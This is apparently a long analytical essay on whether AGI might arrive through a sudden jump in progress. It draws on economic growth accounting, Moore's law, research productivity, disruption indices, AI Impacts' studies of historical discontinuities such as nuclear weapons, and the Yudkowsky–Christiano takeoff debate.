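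The split between the top two rows of the table is less certain than it looks. When the team used estimates from factory productivity instead of employment, the share of growth from firms improving their own products in 2003–2013 fell from 73% to 41%, and the share from creative destruction rose to 49%. New kinds of product still supplied only about 10%. *Innovative Growth Accounting*, which uses similar data but also tracks when plants open and close, credits firms up to five years old with almost half of growth, far more than the earlier study gave to new firms. It still attributes most growth to firms improving their own products.

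Information technology followed the general pattern except during the boom from 1993 to 2003, when productivity in the sector grew by 26.4% a year, compared with 11.8% in the decade before and 10% in the decade after. Creative destruction supplied 36% of growth during the boom but only 15–17% before and after it. Even in a sector that depends on steady improvement in chips, the fastest progress seems to have come when firms were displacing one another, although the team warns that its method is poorly suited to such a turbulent sector.

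### S-curves and the rising price of a doubling

Improvement to any one design usually follows an *S-curve*. Performance rises slowly while engineers learn, then rises quickly, then levels off as the design nears a physical limit, such as atmospheric pressure for Newcomen's and Watt's engines. The early part of an S-curve looks like exponential growth, so no one can tell from the trend alone when improvement will slow.

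Chips have been through at least one slowdown. Moore argued in 1965 that smaller components would let a chip run faster without producing more heat per unit of area. This stopped being true around 2005, after about forty years, and the speed of individual processors levelled off. Makers responded by putting several processors on each chip, and later by replacing flat transistors with ones that stand up like fins. The number of components kept rising throughout, in line with Moore's law, so progress followed an S-curve if measured by speed but not if measured by component count.

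Keeping the count rising took more and more people. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, start from a simple equation:

growth rate = research productivity × number of researchers

Chip density grew at a steady rate of about 35% a year, with continuous compounding. Between 1971 and 2014, the effective number of researchers working on it rose 18-fold. Research productivity must therefore have fallen to one-eighteenth of its 1971 level, a decline of about 7% a year. Each doubling took about 14% more research effort than the one before.

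Suppose chip companies had kept their 1971 workforce instead of adding researchers, and each doubling of chip density had still needed 14% more effort than the last. Each doubling would then have taken longer than the one before. By a rough calculation, there would have been about ten doublings by 2014 instead of twenty-one, and chips would have become about a thousand times denser instead of two million times.

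Bloom and colleagues found the same pattern outside the chip industry. Yields of major American crops grew by a steady 1.5% a year from 1969 to 2009, while research on those crops rose between sixfold and 24-fold. Across the whole economy, research effort has increased 20-fold since the 1930s, while productivity growth has slowed.

Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, a comment on an early version of the study, calls it odd to treat exponential growth as normal. It argues that going from 32 million times the original density to 64 million is a far larger step than going from one to two, so it is hardly surprising that it takes more people. This is a fair complaint about the word "harder", but continuing the doublings still requires ever more research effort, whether from people or AI.

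Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026) make a more serious objection in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*. They followed the patents of all American firms for 45 years and found that patents per unit of research spending had risen on average, but that firms' growth had weakened after accounting for patents. They argue that inventors are as productive as ever but their inventions contribute less to growth. As Asterisk points out, crop yields can stagnate because farmers don't buy the better seeds, even if plant breeders are doing excellent work.

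This could well be right for crops and for the economy as a whole, but it is much less convincing for chips. A company sets a record for chip density as soon as it makes the chip, even if customers are slow or cautious about adopting it. The chip also comes closest, among the cases in these studies, to a single product judged by a single measure, so it remains good evidence that steady improvement gets more expensive.

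### Counting radical inventions

None of this shows whether radical inventions are becoming rarer. Researchers have tried to count them directly by looking at how later inventors and scientists use earlier work.

In 2021, Bryan Kelly and three colleagues identified breakthrough patents by comparing the texts of patents. By their measure, as described in Asterisk, a patent is a breakthrough if its wording differs from that of earlier patents but resembles that of later ones. The top 5% include patents for the telephone, the typewriter, the elevator and frozen food. Fort and colleagues used the measure to check whether firms were just filing more trivial patents. In a 2025 version of their work, they reported that firms produced three times as many breakthrough patents per research dollar as in 1977.

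Park, Leahey and Funk (2023) reached a much gloomier conclusion in *Papers and patents are becoming less disruptive over time*, using citations from 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents. Their *CD index* rests on the idea that a disruptive work makes its predecessors irrelevant, so that later authors cite it without citing what it cited:

CD = (F − B) / (F + B + R)

F is the number of later works that cite the paper but none of its references, B is the number that cite both, and R is the number that cite only the references. If six later works cite only the paper, two cite both and two cite only the references, the score is (6 − 2)/10, or 0.4. Scores run from −1 to 1, and the average had fallen steeply since the middle of the twentieth century.

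The formula gives a perfect score of 1 to any cited paper that has no references, because B and R are both zero. Holst, Algaba and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science*, found about 970,000 papers and 142,000 patents with this score in the original data. A bug in the plotting software had left them off the charts, but they still counted in the averages. Most of the patents, and nearly all such papers in a similar database, had no recorded references. When the team checked a random sample of 100 papers and 100 patents, 93 of the papers and 98 of the patents did contain references, which the databases had missed. Older records had more of these gaps. Removing the perfect scores made the decline almost vanish for papers and shrink substantially for patents.

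*Nature*, which had published the original study, published the critique on August 12, 2026, under a milder title, in which such errors "can partially drive" the decline. VUB, the critics' university in Brussels, went further, saying that almost the entire decline disappears. The original researchers replied the same day.

*Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness* (Park, Leahey and Funk, 2025) applies the critics' statistical adjustment and still finds that the disruptiveness of papers fell by 0.082 between 1945 and 2010, close to the gap between an average paper and one that won a Nobel prize. For patents, the fall was 0.155 between 1980 and 2010, about the gap between an average patent and the landmark patents that Kelly's team had identified. The paper also reports that the critics' main database contained 456 *For Dummies* guides and 26 Dr. Seuss books, which cite nothing.

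The children's books are embarrassing, but they don't settle the matter, because the critics had found much the same effect in the original database. The index has other problems. Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli (2025) argue in *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation* that average scores should drop simply because there is more and more work to cite. The Economist's own analysis, in *Maybe scientific progress isn't slowing after all*, suggests that disruptiveness may have risen between 2005 and 2015. *Towards a framework for evaluating scientific disruption indices* (November 2026) tested several versions of the index against two standards and found that none met both.

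The decline is in real doubt for papers. For patents, which matter more here, both sides find a decline but disagree about its size, and the breakthrough measure based on wording points to the opposite trend. The decline is also in the average. INSEAD, the business school where Park now works, describes breakthroughs as a shrinking share of a rapidly growing literature. That share would halve if the number of papers published each year doubled and the number of breakthroughs stayed the same.

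Even a perfect index of this kind would miss much of what made the chip important. A long series of small improvements put computers into homes and pockets, but the patents for such work should mostly score as consolidating, because an engineer who makes a transistor slightly smaller builds on the previous one, and the next engineer is likely to cite both.

### The chip on the five tests

The integrated circuit arguably passed the new-principle test when it appeared around 1959, since making all the components together was a new way to build a circuit. The denser chips of the following fifty years do not pass it as products, though some of the manufacturing methods behind them might if judged on their own.

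Chips fail the test of a jump relative to trend more clearly than any other case so far. They improved vastly in total, but customers who knew Moore's law could expect nearly all of that improvement.

Better chips mostly made the chip industry's existing skills more valuable. They did much more harm to people in other work, including typesetters, filing clerks and the makers of slide rules and mechanical watches.

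The chip easily passes the breadth test, and semiconductors are one of the standard examples of a general-purpose technology.

Computer chips fail the test of rate of progress. Productivity growth in American business rose from 1.66% a year to 2.30% in the decade from 1993, then dropped to 1.32%. Income per person in the United States has grown by about 2% a year for roughly a century and a half, and chips did not permanently raise that rate, even though they improved faster than any other product of the period.

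## Nuclear weapons and other sudden jumps in performance

Buyers of computer chips could predict most improvements years ahead, but nobody could have predicted the atomic bomb from the history of explosives. Over about a thousand years, from gunpowder to the strongest chemical explosives of the Second World War, the energy in a kilogram of explosive roughly quadrupled. In 1945, the atomic bomb increased it more than two-thousandfold in a single step.

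People who expect AGI to arrive suddenly often mention nuclear weapons. One case doesn't show how common sudden jumps in performance are, so AI Impacts spent several years looking for others.

### Measuring a jump in years

AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* explains how the group calculated the size of each jump. The researchers chose a measure, collected its record values, and fitted a straight line or an exponential curve to past records. They then worked out how many years of progress at the previous rate each new record represented and subtracted the time that had actually passed.

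AI Impacts calls a jump *large* if it equals at least a hundred years of progress, and *robust* if a researcher judges that it clearly departs from an established trend. The second condition matters because many historical records are patchy, and a new point can land far from a badly fitting curve even when nothing remarkable happened.

For explosives, the measure is how many kilograms of TNT it takes to match one kilogram of the explosive. In round figures, this rose from 0.5 to 2 in a thousand years, which is two doublings, or 500 years per doubling. The bomb then raised it to about 4,500:

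number of doublings = log₂(4,500 / 2) ≈ 11.1

size of jump ≈ 11.1 × 500 ≈ 5,600 years

AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* uses more exact data and so gets a jump of about 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate. Leaving out the earliest gunpowder reduces the jump, but it stays above 3,000 years. Fitting a straight line to the round figures, instead of an exponential curve, would make it about three million years. The estimate therefore depends heavily on the choice of trend, but the jump is large under any sensible choice.

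### More power, but not for less money

The picture changes if one asks how much explosive power a government could buy for its money. AI Impacts estimated the cost of as much explosive energy as a ton of TNT releases, in 2014 dollars:

| Explosive | Cost per ton of TNT equivalent |
|---|---|
| Ammonium nitrate, 1920 | $5,600 |
| TNT, 1920 | $10,500 |
| First nuclear bombs, cost of building one more | $16,800 |
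| First nuclear bombs, including development | $111,000 |
| 3,000 American nuclear weapons planned in 2013 | $400 |

The first nuclear bombs were no cheaper than conventional explosives by these estimates, although nuclear explosives later became much cheaper. The comparison is rough and somewhat overstates the bombs' relative cost, because the prices for TNT and ammonium nitrate exclude the rest of a conventional weapon.

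It also leaves out delivery. One plane could carry an atomic bomb, but delivering the same explosive power in ordinary bombs took a fleet. Katja Grace, one of the project's main authors, points out in *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?* (2015) that planes and crews seem to have cost much more than the bombs they carried. The cost of destroying a city may therefore have fallen abruptly even though the cost of explosive energy did not. Grace guesses that progress generally gets smoother as a measure comes closer to what people care about, but she admits that the bomb could be an example of the opposite.

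### Why explosives jumped

Most of the jump's size comes from physics. Chemical explosives get their energy from rearranging atoms, while the first nuclear bombs got theirs from splitting atomic nuclei. *What's up with nuclear weapons?* (Grace 2015) lists the energy stored in a kilogram of TNT as 4.6 megajoules and in a kilogram of uranium as about 80 million megajoules. Even the weakest nuclear source on the list stores thousands of times as much energy as the best chemical fuel, and engineers had no intermediate materials that would have let them close the gap gradually.

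A more powerful principle doesn't guarantee a sudden jump in performance, however. Jet engines can drive a car much faster than piston engines can, but the first jet cars to beat piston-engined ones were only slightly faster. The land speed record then went from rising by about 1.8 miles per hour a year to rising by 164. The first nuclear bombs might likewise have been only slightly more powerful than conventional ones.

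According to Grace, they didn't because a nuclear explosion needs a *critical mass*, enough uranium or plutonium for the neutrons from each split nucleus to go on and split others. With less than that, there is no nuclear explosion at all. A reader objected that weak nuclear weapons are possible, citing the Davy Crockett, an American weapon with a yield of only about ten tons of TNT. But the Davy Crockett was also small, and another commenter replied that in energy per kilogram it looks much more like other nuclear weapons.

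Critical mass can't explain much of the jump anyway, as Grace (2015) argues in *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity*. Scientists discovered fission in 1938, less than seven years before the first bomb. Even if they had built steadily stronger bombs throughout that period, they would have made about a thousand years of progress at the earlier rate every year.

Grace makes this point because some writers compare AI to a pile of uranium. The pile does little as people add to it, until it reaches critical mass and a runaway reaction suddenly begins, as might happen with AI once it can improve itself. That comparison is about what happens inside one pile, so it gives no reason to expect a jump in AI anything like the one from chemical to nuclear energy.

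The late discovery of fission also contributed to the jump. People usually know roughly what a new technology could do and build it as soon as it is barely worth the cost, so the first version is only a little better than what it replaces. When physicists came to think a nuclear bomb was plausible, around 1939, it was already worth a huge effort. The United States spent about $23 billion in 2018 dollars on the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the bomb. About half went on enriching uranium by several methods at once. The money probably brought the bomb forward by years, but the same sum seems very unlikely to have made chemical explosives two thousand times stronger.

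The first nuclear bombs used fission inefficiently. A kilogram of uranium can release about 17 million times as much energy as a kilogram of TNT. The 1945 bomb released 4,500 times as much per kilogram, partly because that figure counts the weight of the whole bomb. By 1960 the best weapons had reached 5 million times. Energy per kilogram had doubled about ten times in fifteen years, after doubling twice in the thousand years before the first bombs.

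### Ten large jumps in 38 trends

*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports that ten events produced large, robust jumps in the 38 trends AI Impacts examined. The approximate sizes below come mostly from AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially revised in 2020).

| Event | Measure | Years ahead of trend |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Tallest structure | Over 1,000 |
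| Steamship *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Ship size | 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Highest altitude of a man-made object | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of travel across the Atlantic | 351 |
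| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Longest bridge span | Over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive energy per kilogram | 7,000 |
| R-7 missile, 1957 | Speed of sending a weapon across the Atlantic | 500 |
| The superconductor YBa₂Cu₃O₇, 1987 | Warmest temperature for conducting electricity without resistance | 140 |

Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32%, had at least one such jump. On average, these jumps made up about 14% of the progress in a trend, and the rest came from ordinary steps and smaller or less certain jumps. Grace concluded that large jumps were more common than she had thought, but still not very common.

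Several of the ten look unimportant. The *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, apparently because its engineer, Isambard Kingdom Brunel, thought it was a good idea. It never filled its holds, lost money for years, and ended up laying telegraph cable. Its size may not have been much of a jump, because warships had been growing at an accelerating rate, and on that trend the *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years early.

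The German army's Paris Gun fired shells 25 miles into the air. The previous record that AI Impacts could find was about one mile. The gun was inaccurate and its shells carried little explosive, and its purpose was to frighten Parisians. Perhaps someone could have built such a gun earlier, but nobody had a good reason to.

These cases fit a wider pattern in which a product's *features*, such as the size of a ship, jump more often than its *performance* at its main job, such as the cotton that one worker can clean in a day. AI Impacts found that 16 product features had an average of 4.6 jumps of ten years or more, including less robust ones. Six measures of product performance averaged 0.3, and none had a jump of a hundred years. This is probably because people who care about a measure look for every small improvement to it. For example, the speed record for crossing the Atlantic rose in small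 steps while ocean liners were competing for it, and in larger steps once fewer people were trying to break it. AI Impacts treats this as only weak evidence. If the pattern holds for AI, large jumps should be rarer on the tests that developers compete over than on abilities nobody is trying to improve.

A jump may also be a sign that faster progress will follow. Fifteen of the 38 trends had a sharp change in their rate of progress, and in 14 of those, at least one such change coincided with a jump. For instance, the record temperature for superconductors rose by 0.41 degrees a year before the new material of 1987 and by 5.7 degrees a year afterwards. Grace describes this pattern as a quick observation that needs checking.

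### How common jumps really are

The 32% figure doesn't measure the chance that an arbitrary technology will jump, because AI Impacts went looking for jumps. It asked the public to suggest some and offered between $50 and $500 for strong examples, according to Discover. The group collected about ninety suggestions and favoured the most promising. It regards its results as a loose upper bound.

Nuño Sempere tried to get a fairer sample for *A prior for technological discontinuities* by taking 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list. Sempere read about each one and judged that 12 (24%) had shown a big jump. If about a third of these would pass AI Impacts' stricter test, that leaves four out of 50, or roughly 10% after rounding up. The assumption is at least plausible, since AI Impacts had already studied eight of the 50 and found large, robust jumps in three. The estimate depends on one person's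 quick judgments, but about one technology in ten still seems a better starting point than one in three.

Some famous breakthroughs produced no large jump. American deaths from syphilis fell steeply in the 1940s, when penicillin came into use, but their sharpest drop relative to trend came around 1940, before doctors had the drug. AI Impacts' *Penicillin and historic syphilis trends* found that the older treatment, a year of arsenic and bismuth, cured more than 90% of those who finished it, compared with about 85% for penicillin in 1944. But the older treatment was so long and toxic that perhaps only a quarter of patients got through enough of it to be cured, whereas penicillin took about eight days and nearly everyone could complete it. Penicillin might therefore have been a large advance on the older treatment in the share of all patients cured, but AI Impacts lacked the data to compare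 that advance with earlier progress, which had also been rapid.

AlexNet, the neural network that set off the modern boom in AI, looks even less dramatic. In the 2012 ImageNet competition, in which programs label photographs, it got 16.4% of the images wrong, while every previous entrant had got at least a quarter wrong. AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* put it three to six years ahead of trend, depending on how one measures error. The competition was only two years old, so there was hardly any earlier data from which to estimate a trend. AlexNet mattered because it persuaded researchers to change methods, which the error rate doesn't measure.

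### How steady progress produces a sudden record

In 1919 John Alcock and Arthur Brown flew a modified bomber from Newfoundland to Ireland in about 16 hours. They averaged 106 knots, about four times the speed of the fastest liner. Planes had become fast gradually. The Wright brothers' first plane, in 1903, could reach 30 miles per hour, roughly the record average speed for a liner in 1909. Grace calculates that if it had been able to cross the ocean, it would have been only about six years ahead of ships. Planes kept getting faster over the next sixteen years without affecting the Atlantic record, because none could fly the necessary 1,600 miles or so without stopping. Once their range reached that threshold, the record jumped to reflect all the earlier gains in speed.

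The threshold was even sharper for missiles. A ballistic missile burns its fuel early and then coasts like a thrown ball, so its range depends on the speed it has reached by then. Ignoring air resistance and the curve of the Earth, its greatest possible range is

range = speed² / *g*

where *g*, the acceleration due to gravity, is 9.8 metres per second per second. A range of 1,600 miles requires about 5 kilometres per second. The missile gets this range by climbing at 45 degrees, and the horizontal part of its speed is then about 7,000 knots. Anything much slower would fall into the sea. The first ballistic missile to cross the Atlantic therefore had to be far faster than any plane, however gradually rockets had improved.

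The Soviet Union's R-7 missile, first flown successfully in August 1957, probably travelled at about 10,000 knots, according to AI Impacts' *Historic trends in long-range military payload delivery*. It could have carried a weapon from Moscow to New York in about 24 minutes, a trip that would previously have taken around 14 hours.

Forecasters could have predicted this jump from the speed of rockets, but not from the record for crossing the Atlantic alone. AGI is harder to forecast because forecasters don't know what level of performance would produce a jump. *Can we use past progress to extrapolate when we'll build smarter-than-human AI?*, on the website for *If Anyone Builds It*, a book on the dangers of superintelligence, argues that a rising trend line doesn't show which level of performance matters in the real world. Even if scores on a test of office work rise predictably for years,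 the trend may not show what score would let a company operate without its office staff.

Breaking a record also doesn't mean people can use the new technology. Mass air travel across the Atlantic began in 1945, 26 years after Alcock and Brown's flight, according to Air & Space's *The Dawn of Transatlantic Flight*.

### Would AGI start high?

AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* weighs the reasons people give for expecting a jump, including some based on human evolution. The group wrote it before completing the historical search, so its description of the base rate as "extremely low" is out of date, but its arguments don't depend on that estimate.

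Performance can jump suddenly when a new kind of product *starts high*. The first plane was about 40 feet wide, and nobody had to build an insect-sized one first. AGI would be an unusually new kind of product, so the first one might already be very good at something important that no earlier machine could do.

AI Impacts replies that people have usually pursued an important goal in other ways before a new product arrives to serve it. If the first AGI could transform the economy, there should also be a jump in some older and broader measure, such as how well a firm can turn resources into profit. Since broad measures rarely jump, new products probably don't often start far ahead of older ones on anything important.

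The bomb is a difficult case for this reply because even the first version did very well on energy per kilogram of explosive, which people had been increasing for centuries. Such a strong start seems to be unusual. AI Impacts' *Observed patterns around major technological advancements* concludes that the first version of a new technology is almost always terrible, and gives the bomb as its clearest exception. The first transatlantic telegraph was more typical, taking 16 hours to send 98 words and failing after about a month. A ship would have been faster for messages longer than about 1,400 words.

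A different argument relies on *payoff thresholds*, such as the fuel efficiency at which a steamship could first sail a route at a profit. Similarly, an AI system that can do 99% of a job might still need a person to work with it, while a slightly better one would not.

The counterargument is that people spend more to reach a threshold if they expect a large reward for reaching it. AI Impacts imagines a gun that becomes a hundred times more useful once its bullets travel faster than 500 metres per second. Gunmakers would be willing to spend nearly a hundred times as much to reach that speed. The gun would be far better but also far more expensive, so its value for money would barely jump. The first nuclear bombs fit this description, since they were vastly more powerful but no cheaper per unit of energy.

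Nuclear weapons fit the theory less well on a closer look. The theory assumes that people had considered the bomb earlier and found it too expensive, but hardly anyone had considered it before 1939. The theory should fit AGI better, because companies have been openly pursuing AGI for years and have had time to spend as much as they think it is worth.

However, value for money matters to whoever buys the technology, and other people may experience its arrival differently. A commenter on Sempere's post asked whether progress in large ships had been continuous from the Aztecs' point of view.

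AGI might also have a threshold at the point where machines overtake people. AI Impacts doubts this, because people vary widely in skill and machines would overtake them at different tasks at different times, but evidence of a narrow human range would change its mind. Image labelling provides a little such evidence, because machines crossed the human range quickly, though it is only one task. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* reports that AlexNet became the first competition entrant to beat a human beginner in 2012, and that another system slightly outperformed the group's benchmark for a highly skilled person in 2015.

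### AGI and the Manhattan Project

In AI Snake Oil, Kapoor and Narayanan call nuclear weapons an "anti-analogy" for AGI. They argue that the bomb was a sensible goal for the Manhattan Project because success would be obvious and have immediate effects. Its use helped end the war quickly. They expect that no particular level of ability will mark AGI's arrival and that it will have no sudden effect on the economy, which they think will take decades to adapt. They therefore consider a Manhattan Project for AGI misguided, since nobody could tell when it had finished.

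They are largely right about visibility. Even a nuclear test can be ambiguous from a distance. One suspected North Korean test was so weak that it might have been a heap of ordinary explosives. Better instruments could have settled that factual question, but they won't settle whether GPT-6 Astra is AGI, because that argument is mostly about what "AGI" means.

The contrast in impact is weaker. The bomb affected one war at once, but the United States had built only nine by the end of its 1946 tests in the Pacific. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) dates mutual assured destruction, in which each side can still destroy the other after being attacked, to the late 1950s. The lasting change in world politics therefore took more than a decade and required many more bombs and better ways to deliver them.

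AGI could also affect world politics sooner than Kapoor and Narayanan expect. In *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, Pimpale argues that a country with a large lead in AI might become able to cripple a rival's nuclear forces before the rival could strike back. He estimates that this would take two to five years after the country gained a sufficient lead. Kapoor and Narayanan doubt that any country could keep such a lead, because knowledge of how to build AI spreads quickly. In May 2025 they estimated that Chinese companies were at most 6 to 12 months behind American ones. If leads stay that short, a rival would probably catch up before the leading country gained this ability. A much longer lead would make Pimpale's scenario a serious possibility, and Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that recursive self-improvement might have some sudden effects.

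### The bomb on the five tests

Nuclear weapons clearly pass the new-principle test. They also pass the test of a jump above the previous trend by a wider margin than any other case here when measured by energy per kilogram, but they fail it when measured by cost per unit of energy.

Nuclear weapons did little to displace existing skills. The plutonium bomb of 1945 used a shell of conventional explosives to squeeze its core, so the project needed explosives experts as well as nuclear physicists. Penicillin, which produced no measurable jump in performance, probably did more damage to an established profession. General practitioners could easily prescribe it, and some British specialists in venereal disease felt they had worked themselves out of a job.

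The bomb fails the breadth test, since it has hardly any use outside war and deterrence.

Explosives improved far faster in the fifteen years after 1945 than in the thousand years before, but nuclear weapons did not permanently speed up progress in the economy or technology as a whole.

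## The evolution of human intelligence as a precedent

Human evolution is a closer precedent for AGI than the atomic bomb, which far surpassed earlier explosives but has little in common with a thinking machine. Humans are the only known general intelligence at their level, so people cite human origins as a precedent, but they draw opposite conclusions about whether AGI would be revolutionary.

*Takeoff* is the period in which AI goes from modest abilities to far beyond human ones. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks the evolution of human intelligence suggests that takeoff will involve a sudden leap. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who used to work at OpenAI, thinks it is weak evidence either way.

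### A modest change in brains

The ancestors of humans and chimpanzees separated about seven million years ago. Human brains are about three times the size of chimpanzee brains, according to *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff*. In *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, the blogger Scott Alexander writes that humans have roughly four times as many neurons as chimpanzees, which have about four times as many as rhesus monkeys. Chimpanzees are not remarkably more capable than monkeys, but humans have developed mathematics, guns and spaceships.

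Alexander counts animal evolution from the Cambrian period, roughly 500 million years ago. Seven million years is 1.4% of that time, and 1.4% of the seventy years since AI research began is about one year. The comparison is forced, as Alexander says, but it explains why the human case worries people who expect decades of warning.

Yudkowsky cares more about how many abilities appeared together. Natural selection favoured ancestors who could chip stone axes, make water pouches and outwit one another. It never favoured skill at nuclear engineering, because nobody practised it. Yet the resulting brains could master the physics, chemistry and metallurgy that a nuclear plant requires. Natural selection also works by adding a few genes at a time to an animal that already functions. In an online discussion with Christiano, Yudkowsky concluded that some small changes to a mind must therefore give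 it abilities in many fields at once (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021).

If AI development goes the same way, companies could spend years building narrow or shallow systems before a fairly small change produces one that can learn almost anything. Earlier systems might have 95% of its technology but less than 10% of its effect on the world, as Yudkowsky says of chimpanzees compared with humans.

### What natural selection favoured

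Christiano replied to this argument in a 2018 essay, "Takeoff Speeds", which Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, quotes and criticises in *Continuing the takeoffs debate*. Christiano points out that skill at technology or science makes little difference to a chimpanzee's survival. Natural selection doesn't favour a trait because it would help the species many generations later. It also acts mainly on individuals, who gain little from passing on knowledge, even if the group gains a lot. A simple change that would have made chimpanzees much better at technology might therefore have been available for millions of years without spreading. Once such changes became advantageous, progress could be very fast.

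Alexander compares this to a company that keeps improving its products but forgets to set up a sales department. When the boss creates one, sales go from almost nothing to millions overnight. Sales can jump like that only if the company has ignored profit for years. AI companies don't ignore usefulness, and a chimpanzee-level AI would be a product with paying customers. If generality makes AI more useful, Christiano expects developers to build in a weak form of it as early as they can and then improve it.

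This fits the pattern in AI Impacts' historical cases, where features that nobody was trying to improve jumped more often than performance at a product's main job. AI Impacts makes a similar reply to the human precedent, suggesting that someone breeding animals for human-like success could probably have produced somewhat worse versions of humans with chimpanzee-sized brains.

Ngo finds the reply plausible but far from convincing because it depends on two assumptions. The first is that some simple changes would have made chimpanzees or other animals much better at accumulating culture. The second is that AI developers will keep pursuing every simple change that would make their systems much more powerful. Ngo's very rough estimates are about 50% for the first and 30% for the second.

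Some history supports the doubt about developers. Researchers neglected neural networks for years after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert criticised an early type in their book *Perceptrons*. Developers also choose a modern AI system's goal and training method but don't design its inner workings, because training adjusts the system's internal settings. If developers can only train for what they can easily measure, important abilities may arise as side effects, much as they did under natural selection. And if new ideas multiply the value of computing power, a good idea found late, when computing power is plentiful, will produce a larger jump than it would have earlier.

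Yudkowsky replies that Christiano explains why the human case might not apply, then goes back to assuming smooth progress without deriving a particular curve for AI. The complaint is reasonable, but Yudkowsky doesn't derive a curve in that discussion either, and he concedes that progress towards generality should look at least somewhat different when developers are aiming for it.

### Brains or culture?

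Another reply is that individual humans aren't so much cleverer than apes, and that language and accumulated knowledge explain most of the difference in what they have achieved. Supporters point to tests in which young children do about as well as chimpanzees at remembering things and understanding physical objects, but far better at learning by imitation. Humans with modern brains also lived for tens of thousands of years without farming or metal. Nearly all the usual examples of human achievement came later, without any comparable change in the brain.

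Culture can itself produce a sudden change. Suppose each person who learns a skill copies it correctly with probability *p*. The average number of learners up to and including the first one who gets it wrong is then

chain length = 1 / (1 − *p*)

At 90% accuracy the chain is 10 people long, and at 95% it is 20. Ngo cites this doubling, and related experiments by Lewis and Laland, as a reason why a gradual improvement in memory or attention might make culture abruptly more valuable. Ngo gave a 40% chance that other animals lack advanced culture mainly because it would be of little use to them without better general and social skills. Ngo gave 45% to Christiano's kind of explanation, that natural selection didn't directly favour cultural skills, and 15% to the possibility that such skills are too complex for less intelligent animals to acquire.

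The cultural account mostly predicts gradual progress for AI. Early humans had to build their knowledge from nothing, whereas language models train on a vast store of human writing from the start, so they have no long period without culture that could end abruptly. However, a system may have access to this writing without being able to make good use of it. If that ability arrived suddenly, the system could absorb in months what took people thousands of years to work out.

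The cultural account is incomplete, because a chimpanzee raised among people doesn't learn engineering. Something in the human brain had to make culture possible. Yudkowsky accepts that people developed writing and science without a new kind of brain, so the dispute is largely about whether the original change in the brain gave people general reasoning or mainly a talent for learning from one another.

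### Other arguments for a jump

AI Impacts collected several further reasons to expect a jump near AGI. Grace (2018) wrote in *Will AI see sudden progress?* that years of debate had changed few minds and that a written list seemed a good start. She didn't find any of the arguments very compelling, but suspected she was missing something because many people who had thought about the subject disagreed with her.

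One argument is that if a threefold increase in brain size made the difference between apes and humans, more computing power might make an AI system disproportionately better. Among people, brain size correlates somewhat with intelligence, and modest differences in intelligence seem to matter a great deal for work such as inventing theories in physics. AI Impacts replies that if extra hardware helped that much, developers would already be using enormous amounts of it by the time they approached AGI, so the last step would bring no sudden gain. The argument would be stronger if research showed that individual humans are radically better than apes at mental skills that natural selection favoured, and that this explains human success more than the sharing of knowledge does.

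Intelligence might instead depend on one simple algorithm. Human intelligence evolved fairly quickly, and some people suspect that many intellectual tasks require few mental moves beyond those needed for the board game Go. If researchers still lack the algorithm, finding it could produce a jump. If deep learning is already the algorithm, the remaining work is mostly hardware and adjustment, and progress would more likely be continuous. AI Impacts objects that people have invented many simple things, yet large jumps are rare. It would change its mind if there were both strong reason to think intelligence is unusually simple even among inventions and evidence that very simple inventions tend to cause jumps.

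The argument from uneven skills is that a machine must be good enough at every part of a job before it can replace a person, and by then it will be far better than people at some parts. For example, self-driving cars might be much better than human drivers at noticing bicycles by the time they are safe enough to sell, so cycling could suddenly become safer. AI Impacts answers that one kind of process often replaces another without causing a large jump, and that people can use a machine's strengths before it replaces them, as drivers already do with computer navigation. To defend the argument, someone would have to find a neglected pattern of such jumps, or show that AGI is a special case in which working alongside people doesn't make the change gradual.

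Speed may be such a special case. AI Impacts concedes that a computer's speed can't be transferred to a human driver. When a person must do some steps of a job, those steps go only as fast as the person, however fast the software is. A slight improvement in the software that removed the last such step could therefore make the whole job many times faster. On the other hand, Ngo notes that people can fill the gaps in an AI system's abilities and so make it useful early. An animal has no such help and must be competent at everything it needs to survive, which is a further reason to expect AI to develop more gradually than human intelligence evolved.

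AI Impacts makes one exception to its doubts, described in the previous section, about a threshold where machines overtake people. If an employer must choose between hiring a person and using a machine, a slight advantage could determine the choice.

The last argument is that finished software is easy to copy. Building the first AGI might take years, but running a million more would only take hardware, and developers would already have plenty of that from training the first one. AI Impacts points out that all software is like this. A new audio player can spread to millions of machines in a day, but it replaces players that were nearly as good. Copying could therefore amplify a jump but not cause one, so the argument works only if the first AGI is already far better than the software it replaces. This seems right, although the number of copies would still matter a great deal to anyone who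 had planned for only one AGI.

### Jumps, fast progress and early arrival

A jump, fast progress and early arrival are different things, and much of the confusion in this debate comes from conflating them. One way to see the difference is to track the share of office tasks that the best AI system can do unaided. If the share stays near 5% for years and the next model can do 80%, that is a jump. If the share doubles every three months, it rises from 5% to 80% in a year, which is fast progress, but anyone following the trend could see it coming. Either could begin in 2027 or in 2047, so neither implies that AGI will arrive early.

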